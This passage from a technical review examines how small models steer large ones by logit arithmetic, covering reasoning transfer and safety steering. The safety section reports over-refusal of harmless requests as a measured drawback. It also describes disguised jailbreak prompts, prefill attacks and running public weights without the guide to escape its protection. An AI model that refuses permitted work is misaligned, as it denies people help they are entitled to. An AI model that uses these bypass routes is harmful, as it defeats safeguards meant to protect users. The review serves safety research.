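| 32B | 14B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 85 |

(For the 32B model with the 1.5B guide, the paper gives a gap closed of 84.1 percent on one test, Minerva. Its own accuracies give 32.5 percent, which is the figure used here.)

The 14B guide closed 85 percent of the gap for the 32B model, but the combination scored only 2.7 points higher than the guide's own 53.5, even though the 32B model is more than twice the guide's size. With the 7B guide, the gains over the guide alone were 1.1 and 2.8 points. The combination beat the guide on average in all three cases where the comparison is possible, though the improvements were small.

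The size of the guide clearly matters, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis. The 1.5B results may be too low, because the available 1.5B model was trained with a different prompt from the one used for steering. That problem doesn't affect the 7B and 14B guides, and the 14B guide still closed much more of the 32B model's gap than the 7B guide did.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logit differences. At each step, a logit difference is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists match in direction, regardless of how large the numbers are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed it for pairs of model sizes along the 50 solutions, and recovery was higher where the similarity was higher.

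This correlation would be expected if steering works by imitating the change that direct training would have made. But four model sizes give at most six pairs, and models closer in size also tend to be closer in ability, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. Developers also can't use it to predict whether a guide will work, because measuring the large model's own logit difference requires training that model first.

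The combined model did better when it had several attempts at each problem. With the 14B guide, the 32B model solved at least as many problems as the directly trained model on all six tests, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On most tests, however, it solved them less reliably.

The method also worked with Llama-3.1-70B and an 8B guide. Accuracy rose from 56.1 to 82.2 percent on GSM8K but only from 5.9 to 7.1 percent on olympiad problems. The guide was trained on GSM8K problems, so some of the larger gain may come from learning how to answer that kind of question. On three coding tests, a 7B guide raised a 14B Qwen model's average from 62.1 to 66.5 percent. The paper gives no scores for the guides alone in these experiments.

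### ThinkLogit

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to steer Qwen2.5-32B with a different kind of guide, a method it calls ThinkLogit. The guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned to reason by imitating long solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over eight attempts.

| Test | 1.5B guide alone | 32B alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit with preference-trained guide | 32B trained on R1's solutions |
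|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 |

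ThinkLogit beat both of its component models on every test, though it beat the guide by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025. On average it closed 30 percent of the gap to the 32B model trained on 800,000 examples. It closed 45 percent of the gap to s1.1-32B, a version trained on 1,000, so training the large model directly on 1,000 examples improved it more than the guide did.

The guide's own scores are probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the same 1.5B model with long answers and reported 28.5 percent on AIME 2024, which is higher than ThinkLogit's 22.5 percent. ThinkLogit's advantage over the guide may therefore depend on the token limit. But ThinkLogit might also improve with longer answers, so the two results don't show which would score higher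 without that limit.

The same doubt applies to a larger guide. Replacing the 1.5B guide with a 7B one raised the combined AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8 percent. In the Gemma nudging experiments, by contrast, a larger guide made little difference. Zhang and colleagues don't report the 7B guide's score alone, but Feng and colleagues measured it at 56.7 percent.

#### Training the guide on both models' mistakes

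The preference-trained variant, ThinkLogit-DPO, adapts the guide to the model it will steer. It uses two kinds of training pair:

- The large model's correct short solution, preferred over the guide's incorrect long one. This discourages the guide from spoiling answers that the large model already gets right.
- The guide's correct long solution, preferred over the large model's incorrect short one. This strengthens the guide where it can help.

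Training on 10,000 of these pairs raised the average by only one point. Mathematics scores improved and code scores fell slightly, probably because all the pairs were mathematics problems. Both kinds of pair were necessary. On AMC 2023, training on the mixture gave a score of 63.7, but training on the first kind alone gave 51.9 and the second alone 57.2, both below the original guide's 62.2.

#### Other model families

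Qwen guides and Llama models have different vocabularies, so their logits don't correspond token for token. Zhang and colleagues matched the tokens once for each pair of vocabularies, using edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one token into another. The Qwen guide then improved Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B on a set of 500 mathematics problems. EXAONE gained the most, 25.9 points. All three large models had already been trained to follow instructions, so these gains were in addition to any from ordinary alignment.

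#### Emulating reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also tried guides trained by reinforcement learning. One of them had trained on a single mathematics problem.

| Large model and guide | Test | Guide alone | Large model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
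| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 23.8 | 35.0 | 37.9 |

The combination beat both models in all four cases, even though the guides were weaker than the large models. But with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the rise from 14.6% to 17.5% is seven more correct answers out of 240, and the rise from 45.8% to 47.5% is only four more. No 32B model trained with the same reinforcement learning is available for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap to such a model these guides closed.

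### Activated abilities or borrowed habits?

These results could mean that the large base model can already reason, and that the small model activates this ability at a few important tokens. They could instead mean that the small model passes on habits such as checking and backtracking, but that much of what direct training would add is missing.

The results from the guide trained on a single problem are good evidence for activation. The guide can't have learned much mathematics from one problem, so the extra correct answers presumably came from abilities the large model already had. The RAST results with several attempts also fit this explanation. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mainly acts at a few critical positions and stabilises reasoning patterns the base model already has.

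Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with branching out, backtracking and checking. Qwen2.5-32B used very few of these words on its own and many more with the guide. This shows that the habits transfer, but a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. To see whether longer answers alone would help, they inserted "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. In another test, they put one long worked solution in the prompt. Both methods made the answers longer, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes fell below the unsteered model's, so the guide contributes more than length.

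In some failures, the steered model does seem to have reasoning habits without the ability to use them. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The steered model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 counters can win. It then listed 21 as a losing position, so it missed the pattern, which repeats every five counters. It went back to checking pile sizes one by one and ran out of space before finding the general rule.

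How the guide learned to reason may also matter. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model generated the text, and the reasoning model determined when to trigger a behaviour such as checking a result. They triggered each behaviour by adding a learned vector to the base model's activations. This recovered about 76 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11 percent of the gain from imitating another model's solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing abilities, while imitation adds new ones.

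RAST, whose guides learned by reinforcement learning, closed more of the gap than ThinkLogit, whose main guide learned by imitation. The training method could explain this, but guide size explains it at least as well. RAST's higher figures come from its larger guides. When both used a 1.5B guide with a 32B base model, RAST closed 27 percent of the gap and ThinkLogit 30 percent. The tests and prompts differed, so these figures don't rule out an effect of the training method.

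### What the 2026 experiments add

Several groups have since used the difference between the small model before and after reinforcement learning to train the large model. In on-policy distillation, the large model writes its own solutions and a teacher scores each token. Their versions score each token by how much reinforcement learning raised or lowered its probability in the small model. This changes the large model's weights rather than steering it during generation, but it tests whether a stronger model can learn anything useful from the difference.

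Feng and colleagues found that a small model can pass on reasoning. R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, and the 1.5B teacher scored 51.3 after reinforcement learning. Training the 7B model to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50, but training it on the teacher's logit difference raised it to 63.1. In another experiment, the logit difference from a 1.7B Qwen3 model brought a 4B model to 63.5 percent on AIME 2025, as high as the 4B model scored when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Neither result should have been possible if the small model could only pass on its own level of ability.

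In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a 4B expert and an 8B student. The student's average on four mathematics tests rose from 17.0 to 51.8, above the expert's 48.8. The signal was strongest on words that plan or monitor a solution, which fits the idea that the difference conveys how to organise the work. On code, the student rose from 57.6 to 60.9, slightly below the expert's 61.5.

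The amount transferred still depends heavily on the small model. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied differences from several experts to the same 8B model, which initially scored 18.4 percent on eight mathematics tests.

| Expert | Expert's score | 8B model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 28.2 |
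| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B after longer reinforcement learning | 50.1 | 46.6 |

The 8B model scored within four points of its expert each time. It reached 28.2 percent with the 1.7B expert and 45.3 percent with the 4B expert, so the smaller expert activated only part of the 8B model's ability. This is the best evidence against the idea that reasoning is a style any small model can pass on in full.

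*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests why. In its simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning removes failing strategies and leaves the relative probabilities of the successful ones unchanged. If something similar happens in real models, a small model's training can only favour strategies that work for the small model. A more advanced strategy that only the large model can carry out would get no boost, even if training the large model directly would have found it.

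Another possibility is that combining the models token by token loses some of the signal. In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a pair of 1.7B models to steer a frozen 4B Qwen3 base model, and separately trained the 4B model on the difference between the pair. Across four stages of the small model's training, steering and training the 4B model gave similar scores in mathematics and instruction following. In code, steering did much worse at the earliest stage and about as well afterwards. At these sizes, steering seems to capture most of what the difference contains without training the large model.

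Steering beat both the 4B base model and the 1.7B reasoning model in mathematics. In code, it first scored below the small model alone, much as proxy-tuning had with CodeLlama. Yang and colleagues traced part of the problem to very large ratios on rare tokens, similar to those Mitchell and colleagues had warned about. Yang's group then allowed a boost only for tokens that at least one small model gave a probability above a set threshold. With this change, steering beat the small model in code as well.

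Transfer between model families is less certain than ThinkLogit's results suggest. Wu and colleagues found that differences between Qwen3 models didn't help Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 1.8 to nearly zero. When they kept the Qwen3 expert but subtracted a Qwen2.5 model instead, the score rose to 8.5. That gain is small compared with those for Qwen3 models, and it came from training, so steering may have a different effect.

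Passing text between the models avoids the vocabulary problem but brings back the small model's weaknesses. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a small model and a larger one take turns writing parts of a solution. An ordinary 1.7B reasoning model lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 96.9 to 89.8 percent. With a 1.7B model trained to help a partner, the score was 96.1 percent, still no better than the 4B model alone. On logic questions, the specially trained model raised the score from 81.2 to 82.8 percent, a gain of two questions out of 128.

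Much larger models benefited more. A 276-billion-parameter teacher raised the score of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points on a set of visual puzzles. Part of that gain may come from the test procedure, because the combined system was prompted for an answer when it ran out of reasoning space and Kimi alone was not.

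## Does the combined model become safe?

A steered model could be safe in three senses. It could refuse plainly harmful requests, it could do so without refusing harmless ones, or it could have no harmful tendencies at all, including any that ordinary safety tests miss.

Papers on steering mostly measure how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and the results are good. Proxy-tuning, for example, cut toxic replies on ToxiGen to zero. The evidence on harmless requests is weaker. The XSTest scores that Gan and colleagues reported for nudging contradict each other, and the dialogue adapter trained only for safety got its score partly by giving replies like "I don't know". Two methods from 2026, AlignBeam and TUSA, were tested for safety in more detail.

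### Borrowing refusals from another model

Training a model further on medicine or finance can make it less safe, even if nobody intends this. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, cite earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless training examples substantially reduced a model's refusals. Their method uses a small aligned model, the "anchor", to steer the first few tokens of a specialist's reply. The anchor was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the main experiments. Most of the large models had a different vocabulary, so AlignBeam has to translate between the two:

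1. The anchor lists its 50 most likely next tokens. AlignBeam turns each into text and looks that text up in the specialist's vocabulary. It drops any token that the specialist would split into several, which happens about 12 percent of the time across model families.
2. Each remaining token gets the average of the two models' probabilities, and the method rescales the results.
3. The three highest-scoring tokens start three separate replies, and the method extends each to six tokens in the same way.
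4. The specialist finishes all three replies by itself. A judge, which is the same Qwen model as the anchor, rates each for harm, and the method returns the safest.

The paper calls this logit mixing, but the formula is a weighted average of probabilities. The average covers only the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, so the specialist can't begin a reply with a word to which the anchor gives a very low probability.

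The table shows results for three specialists and two general base models. The 687 direct requests come from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. WildJailbreak hides harmful requests inside longer, misleading prompts. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "sorry". A separate classifier judges whether the reply is safe.

| Large model | Direct requests refused, alone → steered (%) | Direct requests judged safe, alone → steered (%) | WildJailbreak judged safe, alone → steered (%) |
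|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 34.5 → 88.5 | 53.4 → 96.5 | 22.5 → 27.1 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 28.1 → 91.1 | 75.0 → 96.4 | 43.2 → 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.5 → 76.4 | 45.7 → 89.8 | 19.2 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 16.9 → 90.8 | 51.7 → 96.7 | 21.5 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.6 → 92.1 | 92.0 → 97.1 | 27.6 → 32.6 |

On direct requests, the improvement is large whether measured by counting refusal phrases or by a safety classifier. Chawla and colleagues prefer the phrase count, which they call conservative because it misses refusals worded differently. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, for example, only 7.1 percent of replies to AdvBench contained one of the phrases, although the classifier judged 99.6 percent safe. But counting phrases also makes AlignBeam's gains look bigger, because an unsteered base model often rambles without refusing or giving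 harmful help. For the finance model, the gain is 63 points by phrase count and 21 by the classifier.

It is less clear that these results require a second model. When the researchers started Llama-3.1-8B's replies with "I cannot comply with that request because", the classifier judged 99.0 percent of its AdvBench replies safe, compared with 98.3 percent for AlignBeam. On HarmBench's standard requests, both methods scored 91.6 percent. A fixed refusal is useless for answering a harmless question, so the anchor's value has to come from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

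Alignment training also explains only part of the anchor's effect. Replacing the aligned anchor with its base version still raised refusals on AdvBench from 17.5 to 69.4 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for the aligned anchor. The paper attributes the base anchor's gain to generating several replies and choosing among them. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since refusals reached only 30.4 percent when the anchor influenced only the choice of opening tokens. A better explanation may be that the "unaligned" anchor supplied refusals too, since earlier tests found that Qwen2.5 base models already behave much like chat models.

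The method fails on WildJailbreak. The steered models still gave unsafe replies to most of these prompts, and the finance model did slightly worse than it did without steering. (The paper reports that the finance model's score rose to 41.4 percent, but its table lists 43.2 percent for the unsteered model.) Chawla and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts spread the harmful content beyond the first six tokens of the reply.

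Steering could also reduce a model's existing safety. On the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, AlignBeam lowered the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies judged safe from 62.2 to 52.0 percent. For a version further trained on wealth management, the share fell from 81.4 to 62.9 percent, although this version became safer on direct requests. The larger aligned model was evidently better at recognising disguised requests before a 3-billion-parameter model steered its opening words.

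### Refusals of harmless requests

AlignBeam also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 855 harmless requests that sound risky, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11.0 percent without steering and 22.3 percent with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 8.2 to 30.2 percent. Llama Guard, a safety filter, caught more harmful requests than AlignBeam but blocked about 34.5 percent of the harmless ones.

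These rates are rough because the 22 phrases include "illegal" and "harmful", which can appear in a good answer. The paper also reports over-refusal of 40 percent on XSTest, but this seems to cover all 450 prompts, including the 200 dangerous ones that a model should refuse. It is therefore a poor measure of how often the model refused harmless requests.

Giving the anchor less weight did little to reduce refusals of harmless requests. When Chawla and colleagues lowered its weight from 0.5 to 0.1, refusals of direct harmful requests fell from 91 to 38 percent, but refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard fell only from 20.2 to 17.8 percent. A better anchor helped more. With Qwen2.5-7B as the large model, they compared aligned anchors of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the smaller anchor, the combined model refused 70.7 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests and 62.8 percent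 of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless ones. With the larger anchor, it refused 94.6 percent and 41.1 percent. They attribute the difference to how well each anchor is calibrated, not to its size. The two anchors differ in both, so the comparison can't show which matters, but the better results came from the larger anchor, which is a drawback for a method whose appeal depends on using a small one.

A specialist model also has to keep its skills. With AlignBeam, the math model's score on GSM8K fell from 77.0 to 76.6 percent, and the medical model's score on MedQA fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Both drops are small, but the researchers measured them with different settings from the safety tests. They generated one reply instead of three, used no judge, and gave the anchor a more permissive prompt. The paper therefore shows that AlignBeam can make a model safe and that it can preserve skill, but not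 that it can do both with the same settings.

The medical result is also weak because 13 percent on MedQA, which the paper describes as multiple choice, is less than guessing would get with four or five options. A model that scores this low has almost no measured skill to lose. The finance model was not tested on its knowledge of finance.

### A supervisor with four million parameters

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, used a far smaller guide. Their method, MARA, adds a network of about 4 million parameters that isn't a language model. The large model lists its most likely next tokens, and the network checks them from most to least likely until it accepts one, which becomes the next token in the reply. The large models in these experiments had already been through alignment training, so the network only had to improve their existing alignment.

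The network learned by reinforcement learning, using scores from two 7-billion-parameter Beaver models, one for how helpful a reply is and the other for how harmful. The results depend heavily on how the two scores are balanced. The figures below compare replies from Mistral-7B-v0.3 with and without MARA on SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons MARA won minus the percentage it lost.

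| What training rewarded | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +29.7 | −9.1 |
| Harmlessness only | −39.7 | +65.8 |
| Both, with double weight on helpfulness | −17.4 | +50.8 |

The network made Mistral's replies much less harmful but also less helpful. Some of the lost helpfulness is unavoidable, because refusing a harmful request is unhelpful to the person who made it.

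MARA checks every token, but Zhu and colleagues found that the network usually has no clear opinion. Its entropy was close to ln 2 at most tokens, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. In other words, it was often close to tossing a coin between accept and reject. Their method, TUSA, keeps the same network but follows its decision only where this score is high enough:

score = (ln 2 − entropy) × rarity of the token

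The first factor is zero when the network gives both options equal probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. At 55 to 45 percent it is 0.005, and at 90 to 10 percent it is 0.368. The second factor ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for tokens that appear in fewer documents in a large collection, so it is low for words like "the" and high for words like "trafficking". If the score is lower than a multiple of its average over the previous ten tokens, TUSA adds the large model's token to the reply without a check.

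TUSA's threshold moves with the recent average, so the network can act when its score is high by recent standards, even if it isn't confident. After ten tokens at which the network was almost evenly split, a 60 to 40 preference could be enough.

TUSA skipped about half of the interventions overall. The share of tokens it still checked ranged from 27 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each combination. When they skipped the same share of tokens at random, the results were worse on average on all three safety benchmarks.

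The paper reports an improvement of up to 15.6 percent in "safety preference" over MARA. To win a comparison on this measure, a reply has to be both more helpful and less harmful than the other. It loses if it is worse on both, and anything else is a tie. The 15.6 percent is for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, where TUSA won 61 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 108. Averaged over the five models, the gain over MARA was 6.9 points on SafeRLHF, 4.2 on BeaverTails and 3.4 on HarmfulQA. (The paper's own averages of 7.8 to 9.6 also include comparisons with unsteered models and with a separate training method.)

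Looking at helpfulness and harmlessness separately gives a different picture of TUSA's advantage over MARA:

| Large model | SafeRLHF, helpful / harmless | BeaverTails, helpful / harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +36.2 / −5.5 | +28.3 / −11.6 | +17.2 / −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +13.6 / +4.5 | +28.9 / −19.6 | +11.9 / −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +6.0 / −1.5 | +7.1 / −10.1 | +9.0 / −5.7 |
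| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 / +3.5 | −2.0 / +12.6 | +3.5 / +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 / +4.0 | +8.0 / −0.6 | +0.4 / +1.6 |

Harmlessness fell in nine of the 15 comparisons with MARA, including eight of the nine that used Mistral models. Even the headline result of 15.6 percent comes from a case where replies became more harmful on average. TUSA mostly makes MARA more helpful, with some loss of safety on Mistral models. One possible reason for the loss is that even the network's low-confidence decisions are right slightly more often than wrong, and this adds up over hundreds of tokens. TUSA still improved harmlessness in 11 of 15 comparisons with the unsteered models.

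All these scores come from the Beaver models, which also supplied the reward that trained the network, the same weakness as in the policy adapter experiments. Zhu and colleagues checked the judge against human raters on 100 replies and found 87 percent agreement on harmlessness and 81 percent on helpfulness. They also repeated the comparison between TUSA and MARA for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 also rated TUSA's replies more helpful and slightly more harmful, so the pattern in that row, at least, isn't specific to Beaver. But several differences in the table are only a few points, and a learned judge with a mild bias could produce them.

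### What if the large model is confident?

Steering methods differ in what they do when the large model assigns a high probability to a harmful reply. Suppose the reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The large base model gives "Sure" a 96 percent probability. The small model gave it 90 percent before alignment and 5 percent afterwards.

- Nudging writes "Sure", because 96 percent is far above its threshold. The small model never gets a say.
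- MARA also writes "Sure". It considers only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability, which here means just one, and it has to accept the last candidate on its list.
- Averaging the two models equally, as AlignBeam does, leaves "Sure" and "Sorry" about even.
- The logit difference cuts "Sure" to about 12 percent.

Methods that intervene only when the large model is unsure are therefore poorly suited to stopping a confident harmful reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also found that Nudging makes most of its interventions early, so a reply that starts badly may get little correction later. Uncertainty can still be a useful trigger, since *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used it and reported fewer successful attacks.

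One defense of proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning is that they act on every token, however confident the large model is. The best evidence that this helps comes from a related method that blends probabilities throughout the reply. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model to return to a refusal even after a harmful reply had begun. They then used it to steer larger chat models that were already aligned but lacked this ability.

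When the small model's weight was fixed, a high value made the replies much less useful, and a low value didn't stop the attacks. Wang and colleagues therefore let the weight depend on how often the models agree. While the models mostly agree, the large one has more influence. Disagreement is a sign that the request may be harmful. When it starts, the small model's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and its preferred tokens become available even if the large model ranks them low.

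They tested this with attacks that supply the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful reply. On Llama-2-13b-chat, the attacks' success rate fell from 25–32 percent to 3–8 percent. SafeDecoding, an earlier method that steers only the first few tokens, barely changed it, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because SafeDecoding's expert model hadn't learned to recover from a harmful opening. In a separate test on Llama-2-7b-chat, wrongful refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0 to 20.8 percent, according to a language-model judge. This is the clearest case in which a small model made a large one refuse more harmful requests without many extra refusals of harmless ones. However, the 13B model's GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 26.5.

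Acting on every token also isn't enough if the small model can't detect the harm. In the example, the logit difference works because alignment made the small model much less likely to output "Sure". If the harm were too subtle for the small model to detect, alignment might not have changed that probability, and the large model would still output "Sure" 96 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues' tests of proxy-tuning fit this explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B as the large model and a 0.5-billion-parameter guide, proxy-tuning raised the share of AdvBench replies judged safe from 79.4 to 91.0 percent, but on WildJailbreak the share only rose from 20.1 to 22.0 percent. A 7-billion-parameter guide raised the WildJailbreak share to 31.5 percent, which is still poor.

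The small model also has to be safe itself, because the same arithmetic can transfer unsafe behaviour just as well as safe behaviour.

### When the steering stops

None of these methods changes the large model's weights, so the protection lasts only while the small model is running. AlignBeam stops steering after a few tokens by design. With six steered tokens, the math specialist would begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues extended the steering to 20 tokens for this model, which made the problem much less common but didn't eliminate it.

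Steering doesn't change the large model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the guide. Ordinary alignment can also be undone, as the effect of training on 100 harmless examples shows, but that takes some training. The weakness of steering matters little when a company runs both models on its own servers and controls access to them, but it matters a lot when the weights are public, because the developer can't make users run the guide.

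### Tendencies that refusal tests miss

None of these experiments tests whether the combined model has harmful tendencies, which is different from whether it refuses bad requests. AlignBeam was tested only on single messages of up to 200 tokens, with no attacks designed specifically to defeat it. The TUSA and MARA tests also score replies to prompts. A model could do well on all of these tests and still behave badly during a long task in which nobody asks it for anything harmful.

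Some evidence suggests that base models have such tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on text about AI systems made models more misaligned when the prompt described them as an AI assistant. Adding more text about well-behaved AI improved their alignment, and these models did better than models that received alignment training only after pretraining. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models can drift back towards habits from pretraining after further training. A steered base model has had no further training, so it keeps whatever it learned in pretraining, and steering can only change how those habits show up in its output.

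The logit difference would help with such a tendency if the small model had it too and lost it during alignment. If the tendency appears only in larger models, alignment had nothing to correct in the small one, so the difference between its two versions probably contains little that would help. Researchers could test this by pretraining a large model on extra text about misbehaving AI, steering it with a small model that had ordinary pretraining and alignment, and checking whether the large model's misalignment scores fall as much as they do when it is aligned directly.

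## What does the method need, and what does it cost to run?

Steering saves the compute needed to train a large model, but each reply takes more compute because at least two models have to process the text. It also requires more access to the large model than ordinary use does.

| | Scores needed from the large model | Same vocabulary needed? | Extra models to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adapter | Every token | Yes | One |
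| Logit difference | Every token | Yes, unless converted to bytes | Two |
| Nudging | The top token only | No | One |

### Access to the scores

A developer runs the small models locally, so only the large model's token scores (logits) can be hard to get. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that policy adapters could not steer GPT-4 because its API in 2023 returned text but no logits.

A short list of token scores is a poor substitute for the full set. According to Fei and colleagues, most commercial services revealed at most five tokens at each step. Proxy-tuning combines three models, and their top-five lists may have no token in common. A longer list still causes problems where steering matters most. For example, if alignment would move "Sorry" from 300th place to first, but only the large model's top 100 tokens are available, there is no score for "Sorry" to adjust.

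Nudging needs only the probability of the large model's most likely token, which is included when an interface returns the top five tokens and their probabilities. The interface must also let the large model continue a reply from the word the small model added. The GPT-3.5 interface that Liu and colleagues used always started a new reply, so nudging would not have worked there.

These limits date from 2023 to 2025, and providers can change them. They don't affect anyone who downloads a large model's weights.

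### Matching the vocabularies

The models must share a vocabulary, because adding their logits only makes sense if each position stands for the same token in every model. Liu and colleagues point out that the models need not belong to the same family, but in practice the shared vocabulary usually limits the choice of small model to the large model's own family or its close relatives.

ThinkLogit and AlignBeam solve the problem approximately. ThinkLogit pairs up similarly spelled tokens, and AlignBeam drops tokens that don't translate. ByteSampler, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoids matching tokens by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model.

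The conversion is difficult because a model's predictions depend on how its tokenizer has split the text. In the paper's example, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model given "Hello wor" assigns the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of only about 0.05 percent. Given "Hello" alone, it assigns " world" about 3 percent. In its training text "world" was always a single token, so the model never learned to complete it from "wor".

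ByteSampler therefore considers every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end. Suppose a reply reads "He was born in P". After "He was born in", the large model gave " Paris" a probability of 0.36, " Prague" 0.03 and " Poland" 0.01 (invented numbers, ignoring other tokens). These add up to 0.40, so the next letter is "a" with probability 0.36/0.40, or 90 percent, "r" with 7.5 percent and "o" with 2.5 percent. A second model might split " Paris" into " Par" and "is", but it too has a probability for "a". The two models' predictions can therefore be combined, and the process repeats for the next byte.

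The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, but almost all of them are invalid, meaning the tokenizer would never produce them. For example, a tokenizer with a single token for " Paris" would never split it into " P" and "aris". ByteSampler can detect an invalid sequence by checking each pair of neighbouring tokens, which leaves one possible split for most of the text and a few alternatives at the end. For passages of 100 characters, the method processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than ordinary tokenization, which needed 23.5. An earlier exact method that kept the invalid sequences would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰.

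The table gives the scores from the test, mentioned earlier, in which a small OLMo 2 pair steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | Small OLMo model, aligned | Llama steered by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended instructions (% wins) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

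On arithmetic and general knowledge, the combination beat the better of its two parts by more than 20 points. On open-ended instructions it only tied with the small model, although the paper describes the improvement over that model as consistent. The base model's MMLU score is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so part of the gain there probably came from giving usable answers. The paper doesn't compare these scores with those of Meta's own aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't show how much of the gap between the base model and that version steering closed.

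ByteSampler works with the type of tokenizer used by Llama 3, Qwen and DeepSeek models, among others. Llama 2 and Gemma are not on the paper's list of supported models. Developers may have to match some special tokens by hand, such as those that separate turns in a conversation.

Nudging needs none of this because the models exchange ordinary text, which each model splits into its own tokens before continuing the reply. Passing whole words also mostly avoids the "Hello wor" problem, since a word is rarely cut in the middle. However, Fei and colleagues treat everything up to the first space as one word, and they tested only in English. Nudging would need a different rule for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, because the first "word" of the small model's 16-token draft could be the whole draft.

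### Counting the computation

A language model uses nearly all of its parameters for each token, so computation per token is roughly proportional to model size. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives the extra computation for several combinations from earlier experiments.

| Large model | Small models | Extra computation per token (%) |
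|---|---|---|
| 175B | One 0.8B policy adapter | 0.4 |
| 13B | One 7B policy adapter | 54 |
| 70B | One 7B model | 10 |
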